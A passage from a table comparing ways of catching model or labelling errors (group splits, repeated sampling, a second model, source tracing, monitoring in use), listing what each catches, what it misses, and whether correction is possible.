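| Splitting by reading or group | Errors concentrated in one group | Very small groups, and groups with wrong labels | Only after someone corrects the labels |
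| Repeated sampling | Answers that vary | Answers that are wrong every time | No |
| A second model | Errors particular to one model | Defaults that both models share | Only if the second model reads the items differently |
| Tracing to a source | Context lost on the way to the model | Context the source never recorded | Yes, if a record of the context survives |
| Monitoring in use | Errors that later facts contradict | Steady errors that nobody reports | Only if the right readings come to light |
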